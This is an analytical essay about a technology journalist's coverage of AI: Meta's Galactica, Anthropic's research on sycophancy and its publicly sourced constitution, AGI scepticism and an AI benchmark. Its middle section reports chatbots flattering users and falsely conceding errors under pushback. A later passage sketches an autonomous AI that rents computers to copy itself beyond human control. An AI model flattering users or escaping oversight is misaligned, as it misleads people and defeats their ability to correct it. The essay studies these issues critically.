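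LeCun's broader defence was that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he compared it to a car's driving assistant, which helps a driver who must still pay attention. He told Greene that journalists and academics are paid to avoid being fooled. Greene answered that he wasn't worried about them. He said propagandists would spread the text on social media without saying where it came from, and he couldn't write corrections as fast as a machine could write falsehoods. He hoped European regulators would step in under the AI Act, then still a draft.

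LeCun also argued that the misuse people feared from LLMs had largely not happened. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng admired the technical work behind Galactica and deplored the abuse its makers had received, but thought Meta should have assessed the risks more thoroughly before releasing the demo. Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's makers, largely agreed a year later. In remarks that Willison (2023) republished, he said that an overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks". He complained that journalists had queried it outside its domain, but added that "we should have known better".

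### Who brought the demo down

Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* reported that Meta pulled Galactica after The Next Web had noted its dangerous suggestions. Greene is unlikely to have been the cause, given the timing. According to Vice, Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, the same date as Greene's tweet. His article can't have prompted the decision, because in it he describes the demo as already offline, and his argument with LeCun about the toxicity section took place a day later.

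Others had also started earlier. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* dates the first reports of racist and inaccurate articles to within hours of the launch. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that Galactica attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. This was arguably more damaging than Greene's examples, because it happened when people used the tool as Meta intended.

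LeCun said the team had withdrawn the demo because they were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". In 2024 he blamed Marcus, Black and the software engineer Grady Booch, not Greene, according to a newsletter by Naik (2024). Greene was at most one of many critics. In his own headline, he sarcastically attributed the withdrawal to Twitter users being mean.

Greene's wider claims about LLMs have held up less well than his examples. He wrote that they were "fundamentally unsuited for tasks where accuracy is important" and about as reliable as a random number generator, and that he had yet to see one positive use for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. The underlying problem was real and persists, but Ng explained it more usefully: training rewards a model for producing likely text, and an invented fact can be as likely as a true one. Greene expected no remedy short of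 a breakthrough "on par with robot sentience", but in mathematics a much more ordinary remedy has worked, which is to have another program check every line.

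## Reporting for Cointelegraph and writing since 2025

At Cointelegraph, Greene wrote short, edited news stories instead of the signed opinion pieces he had published at Neural. One of his 2022 headlines for The Next Web called Apple's loss of the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow to DeepMind "the dumbest thing Apple's ever done". His Cointelegraph headlines from late 2024 mostly attribute such judgments to other people. One quotes Elon Musk's complaint that the US tax agency can't pass basic audits, and another puts a cruise line's boast about accepting Bitcoin in quotation marks.

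Prowly lists eleven of these stories. Seven are about companies, including Coinbase, a crypto exchange that had dropped its plans for Turkey, and Microsoft, whose shareholders had voted against holding Bitcoin. Three are about government: Musk's plans for federal computer systems, Donald Trump's pick to run NASA, and Nevada's use of a blockchain (a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter) to secure its election certification. The last gives Indonesia's crypto trading figures. The word "fiasco" in the Nevada headline is almost the only trace of the old voice, and an editor may have put it there.

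None of the eleven is about AI, but the list covers only a few weeks. In October 2023, Greene reported on two pieces of Anthropic research about who decides how a chatbot behaves.

### Chatbots that flatter

The first story was about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had found it in two versions of Anthropic's own Claude, two of OpenAI's GPT and one of Meta's Llama. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

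They found the same weakness in other tasks. The models gave warmer feedback on an argument or a poem if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the models often analysed it without correcting the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

The researchers suspected that the cause was the way companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a second program, called a preference model, to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with that model. This rewards whatever the raters liked, so the chatbot learns to agree with people if raters like being agreed with,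 and it learns to favour the truth only if they recognise and prefer it.

To find out what raters do like, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a formula for the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

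P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight in people's choices, and σ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more popular.

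Greene wrote that people often prefer flattering answers to true ones, which overstates the evidence. The researchers tested this with 266 common misconceptions, asking people to choose between an answer that endorsed the mistake and one that explained it. People tended to choose the truthful answer, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The flattering answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one a preference model rated highest. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, though, and users who did might be more likely to prefer the flattering answer.

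"Often" describes the preference model better. It rated the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, and above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

Greene also wrote that there seemed to be no antidote. Sharma and colleagues had listed several possible remedies, including combining more people's ratings, giving raters help and training on artificial examples. They had also tried a crude one. They gave the preference model a request for truthful answers before it rated any, and it picked more truthful answers than the original model did. No remedy removed the problem, so Greene would have been right to say there was no complete cure.

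Both of his overstatements make the problem look worse than the study did. Otherwise, little in the story suggests that he had called LLMs "garbage fires" eleven months earlier. He could have given more attention to the finding that some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which complicates the explanation based on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, that one form, giving way when a user objects, is largely absent from models trained only to predict text but present in every model they tested that had received further training.

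### A constitution by vote

Greene's second story covered Anthropic's attempt to let members of the public choose a chatbot's values. The company already trained Claude with Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human ratings with a written list of principles. A model compares two answers following an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices guide the training. Anthropic's staff had written or selected the existing principles. They worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask about 1,000 Americans for new ones for the experiment.

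Greene described these people as users. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the full account, describes them as 1,002 adults whom a survey company chose to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They had to have read about or discussed generative AI, but they didn't need to have used Claude. The difference matters because consulting users is customer research, while a representative sample gives a company some claim to speak for the public. That claim covers only the US, and the survey company's tools could not match the sample by race.

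The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website for large online discussions. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant or offensive, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

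A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. Since neither group's share can exceed 1, at least 72% of each group had to agree. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail, even though most people in each group supported it.

This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which describes the method as a promising step toward democratic AI but also as a kind of majority rule. The larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But the software formed only two groups, based on voting patterns, so a religious minority or people with a rare disability could disagree with everyone else and still have no veto.

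Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared roughly half their ideas. The models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Its constitution, unlike the company's, included a specific instruction to give answers that suit people with disabilities.

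The models also responded differently to some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists know it was real, while the company's refused to answer. On political opinion surveys, the public's model matched Americans' answers slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a short policy summary of the experiment, omits this result.

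A sceptical reporter could have asked how much power the public had. Anthropic and its partner supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, decided which submissions were relevant and reworded the winning statements. They discarded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. They set the cutoff at 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. Nobody measured directly whether the finished model followed its principles, or asked the public what the model should do when two principles conflicted.

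Greene could not have drawn on the 2024 paper, and a short news story has little room for such questions. But at Neural he had regularly asked what a product really did. He could also have connected his two stories. The model offered to the public was still trained to be helpful using human ratings, so its training rewarded flattery in the way Sharma and colleagues had described.

### Essays for the Center for AGI Investigations

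Greene returned to writing essays at the Center for AGI Investigations. The center has two members, who can check an argument or read a paper closely but can't run experiments on the scale of Anthropic's. In 2025 he wrote there about chatbots that stir users' feelings, language models in robots, AI and jobs, and what he called "The other AI apocalypse".

The first of these subjects is close to sycophancy. When a user says goodbye, some companion apps respond with an emotional appeal, such as a plea not to leave, which keeps people talking for longer. Greene has also written about *AI Consciousness*, a manifesto by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch expects millions of people to mistake role-play for a humanlike mind. He also thinks AI might develop a form of consciousness quite unlike ours, and that current theories are too immature to tell.

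Greene had dismissed Gato's mix of conversation and block-stacking as an illusionist's tricks. *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter*, in Communications of the ACM, presents the case for combining language models with robots. A robot can already crack an egg or pour oil, but it needs a rigid plan to connect such steps. A language model could detect gaps in the plan and revise it as the robot works. Ishika Singh, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, hopes to build robots that can prepare a whole meal and clear the table afterwards. A language model can be useful for this without being a route to AGI, so such a robot would not refute Greene's larger claim.

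Forecasts about jobs have become milder since he wrote. Newport reports in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs* that OpenAI's Sam Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". Anthropic's Dario Amodei now expects AI to take over large parts of jobs and change what employees do, without replacing the jobs. But Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted in February that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

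### Could AI destroy humanity?

Greene's writing on AGI gives two reasons to doubt that AI will soon wipe people out. First, he argued in 2022 that AGI needs an entirely new approach and won't arrive until the 2100s, which would rule it out as an immediate threat. Second, he saw more pressing dangers in weak systems that people trusted too much or used maliciously, such as predictive policing and machine-written propaganda. The title "The other AI apocalypse" also suggests that he thinks the familiar one gets too much attention.

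The risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who signed the statement were less alarmed than the headlines suggested. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he did not expect extinction and had understood the statement to mean that the risk deserved serious attention without panic. Someone could accept that reading and still agree with Greene about the harm AI already does.

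The best reply to Greene is that a machine could be dangerous without passing his test for AGI. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* suggests thinking of AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", a system that matches experts across many tasks while working unsupervised. Such a system could open a bank account, send payments and rent computers to run copies of itself. Even if Greene is right that AI can't learn without training, the system would be no less dangerous for having learned these skills through years of training in a data centre rather than from friends in an evening.

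His argument from timing is also weaker than it was in 2022, because AI models now complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. Capability alone doesn't show that extinction is likely. A system would also have to escape human control and act against people's interests, and neither follows from its being good at its work. But a distant date for AGI doesn't settle whether a system would do either.

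### Live Science and the exam

Most of Greene's recent work is about quantum computing. In November 2026, his Live Science page included stories about a portable quantum computer built with flawed diamonds and a system that holds 6,100 atoms in place with laser light. About half the headlines announce a breakthrough, a record or a first, which is striking because Greene used to mock inflated claims. However, editors often write headlines, and several of these attribute the claim to the scientists. According to one, IBM's researchers have "dared others to prove them wrong" about a quantum computer outperforming ordinary ones.

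The article filed under AI is Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), about a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 difficult questions from more than 1,000 specialists. Each question has a definite answer that a quick web search won't find. One asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, and another is about the forces on a block sliding along a rail. When the exam launched in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields.

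The low starting score was partly a result of how the researchers built the exam. Greene reported that they tried each proposed question on existing models and rejected any that the models got right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this stage, and reviewers narrowed them down further. Because of this filtering, the early models were bound to do badly, and 8.3% was not a fair measure of how much they knew. Later gains still show real improvement.

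The headline says that a high score "might point to the first signs of AGI", but the article reports that the exam's creators wrote that a high score alone would not suggest AGI or the ability to do independent research. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who contributed a question, called doing well necessary but not sufficient for true intelligence. Greene left this point to the scientists, though in 2022 he would probably have made it himself, at length.

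He also passed over the result most relevant to his own test for AGI. Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Solving them is much closer to learning something new than answering questions about Greek myths is. Greene mentioned the score only while suggesting that such tests have trouble ruling out memorised or searchable answers. Scoring higher on one test than on another is not evidence of memorisation, and ARC-AGI's designers had chosen unfamiliar puzzles to prevent it.

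The scores in his article soon went out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The tools may explain some of the increase over Gemini's score. The caution Greene quoted applies equally to the new score, because the exam still consists of questions that somebody can already answer.
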